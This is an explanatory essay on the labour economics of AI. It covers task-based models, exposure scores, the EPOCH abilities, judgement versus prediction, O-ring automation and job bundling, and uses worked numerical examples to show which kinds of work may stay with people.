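# Which cognitive tasks stay with people as AI improves

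## Tasks, jobs and what it means for work to be human-led

Economists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) changes office and professional work mostly count tasks, not jobs. A task is a unit of work with its own output, such as drafting a contract clause, and a job is a set of tasks. The AI involved is mainly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and then write, summarise, analyse and code on request. Increasingly, it also includes agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal on their own. As these systems improve, some tasks move to machines, people and machines share others, and people keep the rest. Economists disagree about how many tasks people keep, and for how long.

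Job titles are too broad to show which work stays with people, because an accountant or a nurse does many different tasks, and a given machine may suit some of them and be useless for others. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that technology rarely replaces a whole job at once and instead changes who, or what, performs particular activities. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) traces the practice of analysing tasks rather than jobs to a 2003 study of computerisation by David Autor and co-authors, which found that computers took over routine tasks and complemented non-routine thinking and dealing with people.

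The usual list of tasks comes from O*NET, a database of US occupations that the Department of Labor sponsors. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. O*NET also rates each task's importance, relevance and frequency. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its average importance is at least 3, and "supplemental" otherwise. The list changes slowly as work changes, and the notes to the current release report new or revised "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations.

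O*NET's *Management Analysts* entry is one such list, with eleven tasks, ten of them core. Gathering information and conferring with staff about new systems each score 87 for importance, while documenting findings and preparing recommendations scores 81. Because the entry lists writing the report separately from talking to the people it concerns, an economist can ask whether a machine could do each task.

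### Performing, directing and answering for

"Human-led" can mean that a person performs a task, directs it, or answers for it, and a person can easily do one of these without the others. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents do most of the work of reviewing the experiments on people working with AI. The agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed, and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers had fixed the search strategy, the eligibility criteria and the main analyses beforehand, and they checked samples of 30 papers at three stages. They "take full responsibility for the paper's content and conclusions". People therefore directed the screening and answer for it, but did very little of it themselves.

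A person can also perform a task without directing it, as when a call-centre worker reads out replies chosen by software. The employer is responsible for the result.

The distinction matters for employment because the three roles take very different amounts of time. The time needed to screen papers by hand grows in proportion to their number, whereas writing the eligibility criteria takes about as long for four hundred papers as for forty thousand. People can therefore remain in charge of a kind of work even though very few of them do it. Anyone claiming that a task "stays human" needs to specify which of the three roles stays with people.

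### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard economic model of how tasks move between people and machines. In the version in Restrepo's *Automation* (2023), a firm can produce each task with workers or with capital built for that task, such as software. If a worker earns an hourly wage *w* and completes *n* units of the task per hour, each unit costs *w/n*. The firm compares this with the software's cost per unit and chooses the cheaper option. A person may therefore keep a task because no machine can do it, or because a machine can do it but costs more.

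In the model, workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task. Restrepo defends this assumption for narrow tasks, such as receiving and dispatching sales orders, but notes an exception for dealing with customers, some of whom may prefer a human.

Automation affects the demand for labour in two opposite ways. The displacement effect reduces demand through substitution, as machines take over tasks that workers used to do. The productivity effect raises it, because the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the tasks still done by people grow with sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add a reinstatement effect, which comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage. In the model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour. The paper attributes the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement,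 especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Suppose a consultant's report takes 3 hours of drafting and 1 hour of client advice, at $40 an hour, so it costs $160. If an AI system does the drafting for $6, the cost falls to $46 and the labour per report falls from 4 hours to 1. Total hours of work will then fall unless the firm sells at least four times as many reports.

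Whether it does depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price falls in proportion to the cost, the elasticity needed for sales to quadruple is ln 4 ÷ ln (160/46), or about 1.1, using logarithms because the change is so large. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales would less than double, and total hours would fall by more than half.

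| Case | Cost per report | Labour per report | Sales needed to keep total hours | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $160 | 4 hours | – | – |
| AI drafts for $6 | $46 | 1 hour | 4 times | 1.1 |
| AI drafts for $6, a person checks for half an hour | $66 | 1.5 hours | 2.7 times | 1.1 |
| AI drafts for $110 | $150 | 1 hour | 4 times | 21 |

The third row adds a new task, checking the draft. Sales now need to grow less, but the price also falls less, so the required elasticity barely changes. The last row is an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology, one just cheap enough to displace the worker, with almost no saving to pass on. Three hours of drafting disappear as before, but the price drops by only 6 percent, and no plausible rise in demand makes up for the lost hours. Very cheap AI is less harmful to total employment than AI that takes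 over the same task but saves little money.

The required elasticity of 1.1 assumes that the firm passes on the whole saving. If it keeps half, the price falls only to $103 and the required elasticity is about 3.1. The example also assumes that the wage stays at $40. Even if total hours stay the same, the type of work changes. A firm that sold 100 reports needed 300 hours of drafting and 100 hours of advice; with 400 reports, it needs 400 hours of advice. The people who used to draft benefit only if they can advise.

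### Two meanings of complementarity

Optimistic accounts often describe AI as a "complement" to human work, and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Economic complementarity means that cheaper or better AI raises the value of a human task. In the example, client advice becomes more valuable if cheap drafting brings in more clients. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) gives a formula for this effect in an economy where some tasks still need people. An extra hour of a group's labour is worth α × Y ÷ L, where Y is total output, L is the hours the group works, and α is the weight in production of the tasks that only that group can do. As computing power grows, Y grows, and the value of the hour grows with it as long as α stays the same.

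Team gain is the amount by which a person working with AI beats the better of the two working alone on a single task. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity similarly, from the errors that the person, the AI system and the team each make on the same set of predictions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, but fell 0.35 short of the better of person and AI in the experiments that tested both. So augmentation, which means working on a task together with AI, can improve on the unaided person and still do worse than automation, which means handing the whole task to AI.

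A task can have either kind of complementarity without the other. In the consultant's case, AI drafts alone and the person advises alone, so there is no team gain to measure, yet the advice may become more valuable. For the opposite case, suppose an editor finds 70 of the 100 errors in a manuscript, an AI system finds 80, and the two together find 90. The team gain is 10 errors. A better system then finds 95 alone and 97 with the editor, so there is still a team gain, but only of 2 errors. If each error is worth as much to the publisher as before, better AI has lowered the value of the editor's check. A team gain in an experiment therefore doesn't show whether wages or employment will hold up, and a rising wage doesn't prove that people and AI work well together.

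### Exposure scores

The best-known numbers about AI and work are exposure scores. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the most influential set in *GPTs are GPTs*, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each O*NET task, at equal quality. A task scored 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. A job's exposure is the weighted average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double.

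By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Analysts still use these figures, although they date from early 2023 and are based on far weaker AI than that of late 2026.

The consultant's exposure score depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. If drafting scores 1 and advice scores 0, the job's exposure is 0.75 when tasks are weighted by time, but 0.5 when the two core tasks count equally, as in the 2023 method. If drafting needed special software, the time-weighted score would drop to 0.375. The calculation leaves out prices and demand, so it can't be used to predict whether the firm will sell two reports or twelve for each one it used to sell. Eloundou and colleagues describe exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact that does not distinguish between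 helping workers and displacing them.

The headline figures depend heavily on how much credit researchers choose to give tasks that need software nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues recomputed the 2023 scores with different amounts of credit for these tasks and counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

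Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same tasks and rubric to three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less so. When Yin and colleagues used the ratings to estimate effects on county labour markets, the result went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on the model, which is a serious problem for any study that relies on one set of scores.

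Updating the scores also changes how occupations rank. Mouchel and colleagues had seven recent models rate the tasks again using evidence about current AI and working conditions, then weighted the models' answers to fit records of actual use. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

Even perfect ratings would leave some things out. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point to knowledge that workers cannot put into words, to relationships, and to the flow of work between listed tasks. A plain average also treats tasks as if they added up, but *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that one task may hold up all the others. The 2023 paper acknowledged that if jobs do not really break down into tasks, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". Its raters also tended to have trouble with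 tasks for which a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy. A question about time saved cannot capture who may direct such work or must answer for it. The scores are best read as showing where AI might matter. Researchers measure what people actually hand over to AI separately, using usage records.

### Four views of what stays with people

Economists offer four competing accounts of which work will stay with people. The first is that certain human abilities, especially judgement, stay scarce and gain value as AI gets cheap. The second is that the tasks in a job are hard to separate, so AI mostly helps whoever already holds the job. The third is that the outcome depends on expertise, specifically on whether AI removes the skilled part of the work or the part anyone could do. The fourth is that human-led work is a passing stage, which ends once machines do every task more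 cheaply. The accounts differ on how fast AI takes over whole tasks, whether a person still improves on what AI produces alone, whether judgement, context and trust are really different from other work, and whether the work left to people grows and who will be able to do it.

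## The view that some human abilities stay scarce

One way to predict which tasks people will keep is to list the abilities that machines lack and see which tasks need them. Many tasks need the same few abilities, such as persuading people or deciding what matters, so a short list can cover the whole economy. If machines lack an ability for a reason that better machines won't remove, it stays scarce and should become more valuable because it complements what machines do. The dispute is mostly about what that reason is, and economists have had to change their explanation more than once.

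### From written rules to learning by example

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that the computers of 2003 could not do some tasks because a programmer had to write out the rules. They classified tasks as manual or cognitive, and as routine or non-routine. A routine task, such as bookkeeping, follows explicit rules that a machine can carry out. A task is non-routine if nobody understands it well enough to write those rules down. Whether a task is routine has little to do with how hard people find it, since long division is routine and recognising a friend's face is not.

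The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. A manager can sense that a client is losing interest without being able to say how. Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox. Tasks that depend on such knowledge are safe from software for as long as somebody has to put the software's rules into words.

Machine learning removed that condition. Engineers can build a system that reads handwriting without explaining how to recognise a badly written seven. They collect images of handwritten characters along with the right answers. The system guesses, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce it, and this repeats until the system guesses well on new images.

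Autor, Levy and Murnane gave reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque and driving through city traffic as examples of non-routine tasks. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne (2013) observed in *The Future of Employment* that engineers understood both problems well enough to automate many related tasks. They explained that data make a vague task well defined by letting engineers measure success. Google, for example, used United Nations documents, which human experts translate into six languages, to score and improve its translation software.

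Frey and Osborne still expected three bottlenecks to hold machines back: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 US occupations from the skills each requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They put about 47 percent of jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70 percent. In slides on the United Kingdom, Osborne put 87 percent of creative jobs at low risk and none at high risk.

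Predictions about computer-based creative and social work have proved least accurate. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared Frey and Osborne's forecast with a measure of how well Microsoft's Copilot handled each occupation's activities in 2024. Writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service scored high, although Frey and Osborne had rated many of these occupations as fairly safe. The paper also cites an experiment in which people found ChatGPT 3.5's jokes at least as funny as human ones, and another in which language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56 percent for people. The models learned from text that creative people had already written, so they didn't need explicit rules for creativity. Creativity had seemed safe partly because nobody could write such rules.

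Employment followed the forecast only loosely. Telemarketing jobs, with a forecast risk of 0.99, fell by 51 percent between 2019 and 2024, but technical writing jobs, at 0.89, rose by 9 percent. In Broady and colleagues' sample, high-risk occupations shrank by 3 percent on average and moderate-risk ones by 6 percent. Like an exposure score, the forecast left out prices and demand.

### The EPOCH list

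The best-known current list is EPOCH, by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management. The name stands for empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. Each word covers several abilities. For example, "opinion" includes judgement and ethics, and "hope" includes vision and leadership.

Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), in *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, derive the list from the statistics of machine learning. An AI system approximates patterns in data, so they expect it to do badly when there is little data, when a case is very unlike the data, when several answers are acceptable, when the goal is a relationship, or when people act on beliefs that contradict the observed odds. According to *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other in the Workplace* (2025), they then interviewed experts to identify what lets people work in those situations.

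Loaiza and Rigobon give the example of a university choosing between two applicants. The first has a grade average of 4.2, a private school education and summer camps at Harvard. The second has a 4.1, a public school education, a weekend job and a mother who works two jobs. A system that goes by grades picks the first. They say more information about the second applicant would not fix this, because there are too few similar cases to learn from and because the choice depends on how much the university cares about equal opportunity.

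The first of those reasons is weak against today's language models, which can read a description of a student's life and take it into account without thousands of matching cases. The second is stronger, because the university can't learn how much weight hardship deserves from its records of grades, however many it has.

To apply the list to the whole economy, Loaiza and Rigobon grouped the nearly 19,000 O*NET tasks into 750 clusters, because O*NET words each task for a single occupation, which makes similar tasks hard to match. MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings* cites a cluster for building sales websites as an example. They scored each cluster on its risk of automation, its potential for augmentation and its reliance on EPOCH abilities. A language model did the EPOCH scoring, so the doubts about exposure scores that change with the model apply here too.

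They found that US work shifted towards EPOCH tasks between 2016 and 2024. People did these tasks more often, and the tasks that O*NET added in 2024 scored higher than existing tasks and those that disappeared, according to a press release from MIT Sloan (2025). All five groups of abilities were associated with rising employment, hope most strongly and opinion next. High scores for automation and for augmentation were both associated with falling employment. MIT Sloan's explanation for the augmentation result is that a firm whose workers produce more can expand without hiring. An AI system that only helps people can therefore still reduce employment, as in the consultant's case when sales grow too little.

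These results are weak evidence that AI cannot do EPOCH tasks. In *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Loaiza and Rigobon describe their regressions as non-causal. Most of the period they studied came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Occupations that rely on social skills had already grown faster than others from 1980 to 2012. A long-running move towards management and care work would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

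The list also mixes very different abilities. Its latest version, in *The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026), includes physical presence and belonging alongside causal reasoning, critical thinking and synthesis. Software cannot be physically present at a bedside, but people ask language models to synthesise documents every day. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the scores depend on a comparison of human and AI abilities that nobody has yet done well. He also finds it odd that the list leaves out personal experience, which may be the most important thing people bring to work.

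### Experience that leaves no record

The most ambitious recent argument, in Wong's *The Skill Content of AI* (2026), is that training data leave out personal experience. A nurse who notices that a patient's "I'm fine" is untrue may write a note about it, and the note can enter a training set, but what the nurse felt and noticed in the room cannot. Wong concludes that AI has no data on this "first-personal" part of work, however much computing power it gets. The claim is about data, not about whether machines are conscious.

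Wong's model gives each task two inputs: *D*, skill that a person or machine can learn from records, and *H*, skill that comes only from first-hand experience. Output is

*q* = [(1 − α) × *D*^((σ−1)/σ) + α × *H*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here α is the weight of first-hand skill in the task, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one skill makes up for the other. AI's *H* is exactly zero.

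In a task with α = 0.5, a person with *D* = 1 and *H* = 1 produces an output of 1. If σ = 2, the skills are substitutes, and an AI system with *H* = 0 produces *D*/4, so it matches the person once it has four times their recorded knowledge. Wong's example is customer service, where a caller who gets the right answer doesn't need much empathy. If σ = 0.5, the skills are complements, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.5/*D* + 0.5/*H*). With *H* at zero, output is zero however large *D* becomes. A doctor telling a patient about a cancer needs both medical knowledge and the ability to read the patient, so Wong considers this task permanently beyond AI's ability.

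As AI takes over some tasks, spending shifts towards those it cannot do. The supply of first-hand skill is limited, so wages for it rise. The return to skill learned from records can fall at first, but it can then recover because people also need that knowledge to do the remaining tasks well.

The claim of permanence depends on *H* being exactly zero. Suppose recordings of doctors and patients gave AI 0.01 of the doctor's first-hand skill. With σ = 0.5 and enough recorded knowledge, its output would approach 0.02. In the standard task model, the cheaper producer gets the task, so AI would get it once it cost less than 2 percent as much as the doctor. But fifty terrible conversations don't replace a good one, and a hospital would insist on a minimum quality. The task would then stay with doctors only until AI reached that quality, and theory would no longer fix the limit.

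Handwriting recognition is a reason to doubt that the value is zero. Software learned to read handwriting from images paired with the correct text, without anything like a person's experience of reading. Machines may likewise learn to respond well to a frightened patient from records of what good clinicians did and what happened next. Wong would reply that the records leave out the signals those clinicians were responding to. That is plausible for in-person meetings, but less so for work already done over text or video. One of Wong's examples is IKEA, which retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote design consultants after a chatbot took over many customer inquiries. A company can record most of the communication between a remote consultant and a client.

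Wong also measured how much 746 occupations depend on dealing with people, using ten O*NET ratings such as persuasion and caring for others. More social occupations have higher AI exposure scores, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 across three sets of scores. They should have lower scores if the scores captured the protection that the theory predicts. Most of the link disappears when Wong controls for how much thinking a job involves, with the standardised coefficients dropping to between 0.05 and 0.22. Exposure scores mostly reflect mental complexity, which is why they place nurses and teachers near office clerks and paralegals.

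This is a useful criticism of exposure scores, but it doesn't show which jobs are safe. Customer service representatives score high on the index, but they are Wong's own example of workers AI can replace. The index measures α, the weight of dealing with people, but leaves out σ, which determines whether AI can do the task without that skill.

### Prediction and judgement

In work from 2018 and 2019, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb split a decision into prediction, which means estimating what is true or what will happen, and judgement, which means deciding how much each outcome is worth. They treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. The question is then whether cheaper prediction makes judgement, their candidate for the scarce ability, more valuable.

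A bank screening card payments needs to know how likely fraud is and how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missed fraud costs it $400 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $20. If the probability of fraud is *p*, letting the payment through costs $400 × *p* on average, and blocking it costs $20 × (1 − *p*). Blocking is cheaper when *p* is above 20/420, or about 4.8 percent. Better prediction makes *p* more accurate, but the bank still has to work out the two costs separately.

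Suppose 1,000 payments all look 3 percent likely to be fraudulent. The bank lets them through and loses $12,000 on 30 frauds. A better system separates them into 100 payments with a 21 percent risk and 900 with a 1 percent risk. The bank blocks the 100, which costs $1,580, or $20 for each of the 79 honest customers among them, and loses $3,600 on the nine frauds it misses. If wrongly blocking a payment costs $200 instead, perhaps because the customer leaves, the system is worthless to the bank because blocking the 100 payments would cost more than the fraud it prevents.

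| Cost of a wrongly blocked payment | Block above | Loss with the old prediction | Loss with the better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 4.8% | $12,000 | $5,180 |
| $200 | 33.3% | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The bank can use AI to estimate part of these costs, such as how many customers leave after a blocked payment. It still has to decide how much weight to give to stranding an honest customer at a hotel desk, beyond the lost fees, but it can decide this once for millions of payments. Judgement stays human here in that people direct the task and answer for it, while software performs it. In 2013, Frey and Osborne already described fraud detection as almost completely automated.

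### Bicycles for the mind

More open-ended work needs fresh judgement along the way. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models this kind of work as a worker improving a product in rounds. In each round, the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ ("opportunity judgment"), or else stops. Carrying out the improvement takes effort and "implementation skill". The worker then gets value from a successful result with probability α ("payoff judgment"), which here measures the ability to choose the right action.

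A better tool always adds more to the output of the person who is better at spotting what to improve. If we ignore discounting, a worker makes γ/(1 − γ) attempts on average, which is one attempt when γ = 0.5 and four when γ = 0.8. If a tool raises the net value of each attempt from $100 to $150, the first worker's output rises from $100 to $150 and the second's from $400 to $600. The gap between them widens from $300 to $450.

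An AI tool is usually worth more to someone with good payoff judgement, since better diagnosis is worth little to a doctor who cannot identify a treatment. But people also put in less effort when they have a tool. If they cut back so far that the work succeeds less often, the tool adds less for someone with good payoff judgement. Agrawal and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI makes every kind of judgement more valuable.

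Implementation skill loses value because the AI tool substitutes for it. If workers differ enough in that skill, a better tool first narrows pay gaps, then widens them as differences in the ability to spot opportunities come to matter more. On this view, the early workplace studies, in which novices gained most from AI, reflect the first phase. That interpretation is possible, but those studies cannot show that pay gaps will later widen.

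The model also covers full automation, which requires people to specify the judgement beforehand. Suppose an automated system is 90 percent as good as the person at spotting improvements, so that γ falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The average number of attempts then drops from 4 to about 2.6. This 10 percent loss of judgement reduces the value by 36 percent, unless the machine makes up for it by being cheaper or more reliable in each round. Agrawal and colleagues also predict that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because they let a person do more.

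This prediction assumes that the tool improves while automated judgement stays the same. If AI also gets better at spotting opportunities and choosing between outcomes, the advantage of keeping the person shrinks and may disappear. The model also assumes that human judgement is always at least as good as the machine's, so the model cannot be evidence that people will keep that advantage.

### Can AI learn what people value?

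The main objection to this approach is that AI can learn values from examples, much as it learned handwriting, despite Polanyi's paradox. Suppose a bank's staff have regularly let through payments with a 4 percent risk of fraud and blocked those with a 6 percent risk. Their cut-off is around 5 percent, which implies that they treat a missed fraud as about 19 times as bad as a wrongly blocked payment. A system can work out this ratio from their decisions even if none of them could have stated it.

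Agrawal and colleagues reply that past choices cover only past situations. After a hurricane, honest customers may urgently need to pay for hotel rooms, and wrongly blocking a payment might be as bad as losing $500. The cut-off for blocking a payment should then rise from 4.8 to about 56 percent, but the bank's ordinary records would not show this. They accept that automation works where the necessary judgement is simple and stable, and give fraud detection as an example. Their argument is strong against a filter with a fixed cut-off, but weaker against a language model, because staff can tell the model about the hurricane and it can suggest a new cut-off. Experiments on AI judgement are needed to test whether such suggestions are good enough to follow.

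Rigobon accepts that engineers have workarounds for AI's weaknesses but calls several of these workarounds "externally imposed". Alignment training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, can deal with questions that have several defensible answers, but somebody outside the model has to choose the preferences. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a model gets its values automatically from the data. It is much weaker as a prediction about employment, because very few people can choose the preferences for a model.

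A second objection is that every list reflects the tools of its day. Driving and handwriting dropped off the list within ten years of 2003, and much creative and social work on a screen followed within about ten years of 2013. Wong answers that the new limit comes from what gets recorded, so better algorithms won't move it. But Wong also argues that benchmarks are worst at measuring the best-protected tasks, since nobody can specify the right response to a grieving relative in advance. That makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever an AI system passes a test, the theory's defenders can say the test never measured first-hand skill. Researchers can get round this by measuring results instead of responses. For example, they could compare how well patients understand their illness and keep to their treatment after a doctor or an AI system gives them the diagnosis.

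## The view that tasks in a job cannot be pulled apart

Several economists think that the links between tasks, more than AI's ability at each one, determine which tasks people keep. A list of scarce abilities predicts who does what only if a firm can give each task to whoever does it best, and often it can't. A lawyer who has read the documents argues the case better, and a customer who calls about a bill may turn out to have a different problem. A person may therefore keep work that AI does well because taking it away would spoil or delay the rest, or lose work they do better than AI because AI already does everything around it.

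### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Much of this work builds on a model that Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, making a product takes several tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and the product's value is those qualities multiplied together. A worker who does ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 each produces a value of 0.90. At 0.95 each, the value is 0.60, and if one task fails completely, it is zero. Autor applied the model to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

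In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to this model. A worker has a fixed number of hours and does a task better the more time they spend on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spreads the freed time over the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In a simple model of a job with two tasks, the quality of each task equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Output is highest when the worker splits the day evenly, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine of quality *m* takes over one task, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and do it at quality 1, so output becomes *m*. A machine of quality 0.5 is no better than the worker was, but it doubles output to 0.5. Even a machine of quality 0.3 raises output, although it does the task worse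 than the worker did. A machine of quality below 0.25 lowers output, so it isn't worth using even if it is free.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the general case. If a worker does *n* tasks at quality *q* each and machines take over *k* of them, output rises when the machines' quality is above

*q* × (1 − *k*/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one of them needs only 39 percent of the worker's original quality. If machines take over nine, they need 77 percent on each task, because their lower quality compounds across nine tasks and the worker has only one task left to spend the freed time on.

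These comparisons leave out costs. Suppose a perfect product is worth $1,000 a day, the worker earns $200 a day, and a machine costs $20 a day for each task. A worker without a machine produces $250 of value a day, so the firm makes a profit of $50.

| Machine quality | Profit if the machine does one task | Profit if it does both | Most the firm would pay to keep the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $280 | $210 | $270 |
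| 0.7 | $480 | $450 | $230 |
| 0.8 | $580 | $600 | $180 |
| 0.9 | $680 | $770 | $110 |
| 1.0 | $780 | $960 | $20 |

If the firm also gives the second task to a machine, it loses $1,000 × *m* × (1 − *m*) of output. It makes the switch once the wage is higher than that loss plus the price of a second machine. At a wage of $200, this happens when *m* passes about 0.76. The worker still does the task perfectly, but the extra output is now worth less than what the firm saves by using a machine.

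Gans and Goldfarb show that pay can rise under partial automation, and the last column suggests how long the rise might continue. Without a machine, the firm would pay the worker up to $250. With a machine of quality 0.5, it would pay up to $270, because the worker and the machine together produce $480 after the machine's cost and the firm could earn $210 without the worker. As the machine improves further, the most the firm would pay falls towards the price of a second machine. Gans similarly warns that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative. Garicano, in *A New Year's letter to a young person*, expects workers with simple tasks to become steadily more productive and richer "until their work is worth nothing".

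Firms also adopt automation in large steps. In the example, the worker's day stays the same length as the machine improves from 0.27 to 0.76, and then the job disappears. Output per worker rises during that improvement, so the firm needs fewer workers unless it sells more. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return on the others. Set-up costs strengthen the effect. Imas points out that a $10 million system saves the whole wage if it automates the last human task in a job, but not if 19 other tasks still need the worker. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores. Gans and Goldfarb likewise conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

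Learning can also link tasks. *Workflows and Automation* models workers who get better at one task by doing related ones. In the model, automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing them to stay good at the rest. The gain comes when the last tasks in the group are automated.

The focus mechanism matters more when quality responds strongly to time. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the worker in the two-task job produces 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 unaided, and a machine of quality 0.5 adds nothing. A manager freed from scheduling, one of Gans's examples, may negotiate better, but probably not twice as well. Many office tasks also aren't essential in Kremer's sense. For example, a consultant who keeps a sloppy timesheet can still write a good report.

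### Strong and weak bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks and a cost of splitting them between performers. AI can help the worker with one task, or do that task alone while a person does the other. If the cost of splitting is low, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over one task and the worker keeps only the other, which reduces demand for workers if the lower price doesn't raise sales enough. If the cost is high, the job is a strong bundle. The worker keeps both tasks, becomes more productive with AI's help, and keeps more of the revenue.

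Suppose a consultant paid $40 an hour spends three hours drafting a report and one hour advising. If a $6 AI system helps with the drafting and cuts it to one hour, the report costs $86. If the AI drafts alone for the same $6, the report costs $46 plus the time the consultant needs to catch up on a draft somebody else wrote. The AI's drafting skill is the same in both cases, but the firm should split the job only if catching up takes less than an hour.

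Garicano's *The task is not the job* lists three features that make splitting a job expensive. One is unpredictable demand. If a firm could tell in advance which customers had a simple problem, it could send those to AI and the rest to people. Wu visited a large customer-service company in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. Human agents still worked out what customers meant but didn't say, and handled the conversations that might end up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from the routine part would take "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", which would cost too much.

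The second reason tasks are hard to separate is shared context, which Garicano calls production spillovers. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. The third is that when AI and a person produce something together, nobody can easily tell which of them made a mistake. Banks, regulators and clients want someone to hold liable, so they prefer to deal with a person who is responsible for all of the work.

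Garicano's main example is accounting. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and expects their number to grow by 5 percent through 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6 percent. Both groups work with the same ledgers, but Garicano argues that recording and reconciling transactions is easy to separate from the clerk's job, whereas an accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal risk.

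The comparison fits the theory but is weak support for it. The growth figures are forecasts, and they would look the same if accountants were simply more expert than clerks or if the law reserved certain work for them. Nobody measured how much would be lost by splitting either job. Without that measurement, an economist can label any job a strong or weak bundle according to whether it survives or shrinks. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to estimate how much time people lose when they take over half-finished work, then see whether AI takes over fewer tasks where that loss is large.

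Garicano, Li and Wu extend the argument in their book *Messy Jobs*. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk at Princeton, the central idea is an autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can do a task without a person. AI helps workers until it reaches that threshold, as cruise control helps a driver, and replaces them once it passes it. The threshold is higher for messier jobs, where tasks come bundled or depend on relationships. Garicano sorts work into three tiers: clean tasks with checkable results, strong bundles, and jobs that rest on authority and relationships. He expects only a few percent of jobs to fall in the first tier and most careers to fall in the second. He also says that economists lack good research on which bundles will survive, so these proportions are informed guesses.

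### Chains of steps run by AI

The order in which work happens matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, divide production into steps, which correspond to O*NET's tasks. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also run several steps in a row, which they call an AI chain, and a person then checks only the end result. For example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. AI might run the middle three steps as a chain, so that the data scientist sees only the draft.

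If the draft is bad, the data scientist asks again. The expected time for a chain is therefore *t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …), where *t* is the time to request and check one attempt and each *q* is the probability that AI gets that step right. Adding a step makes failure more likely but does not require another check.

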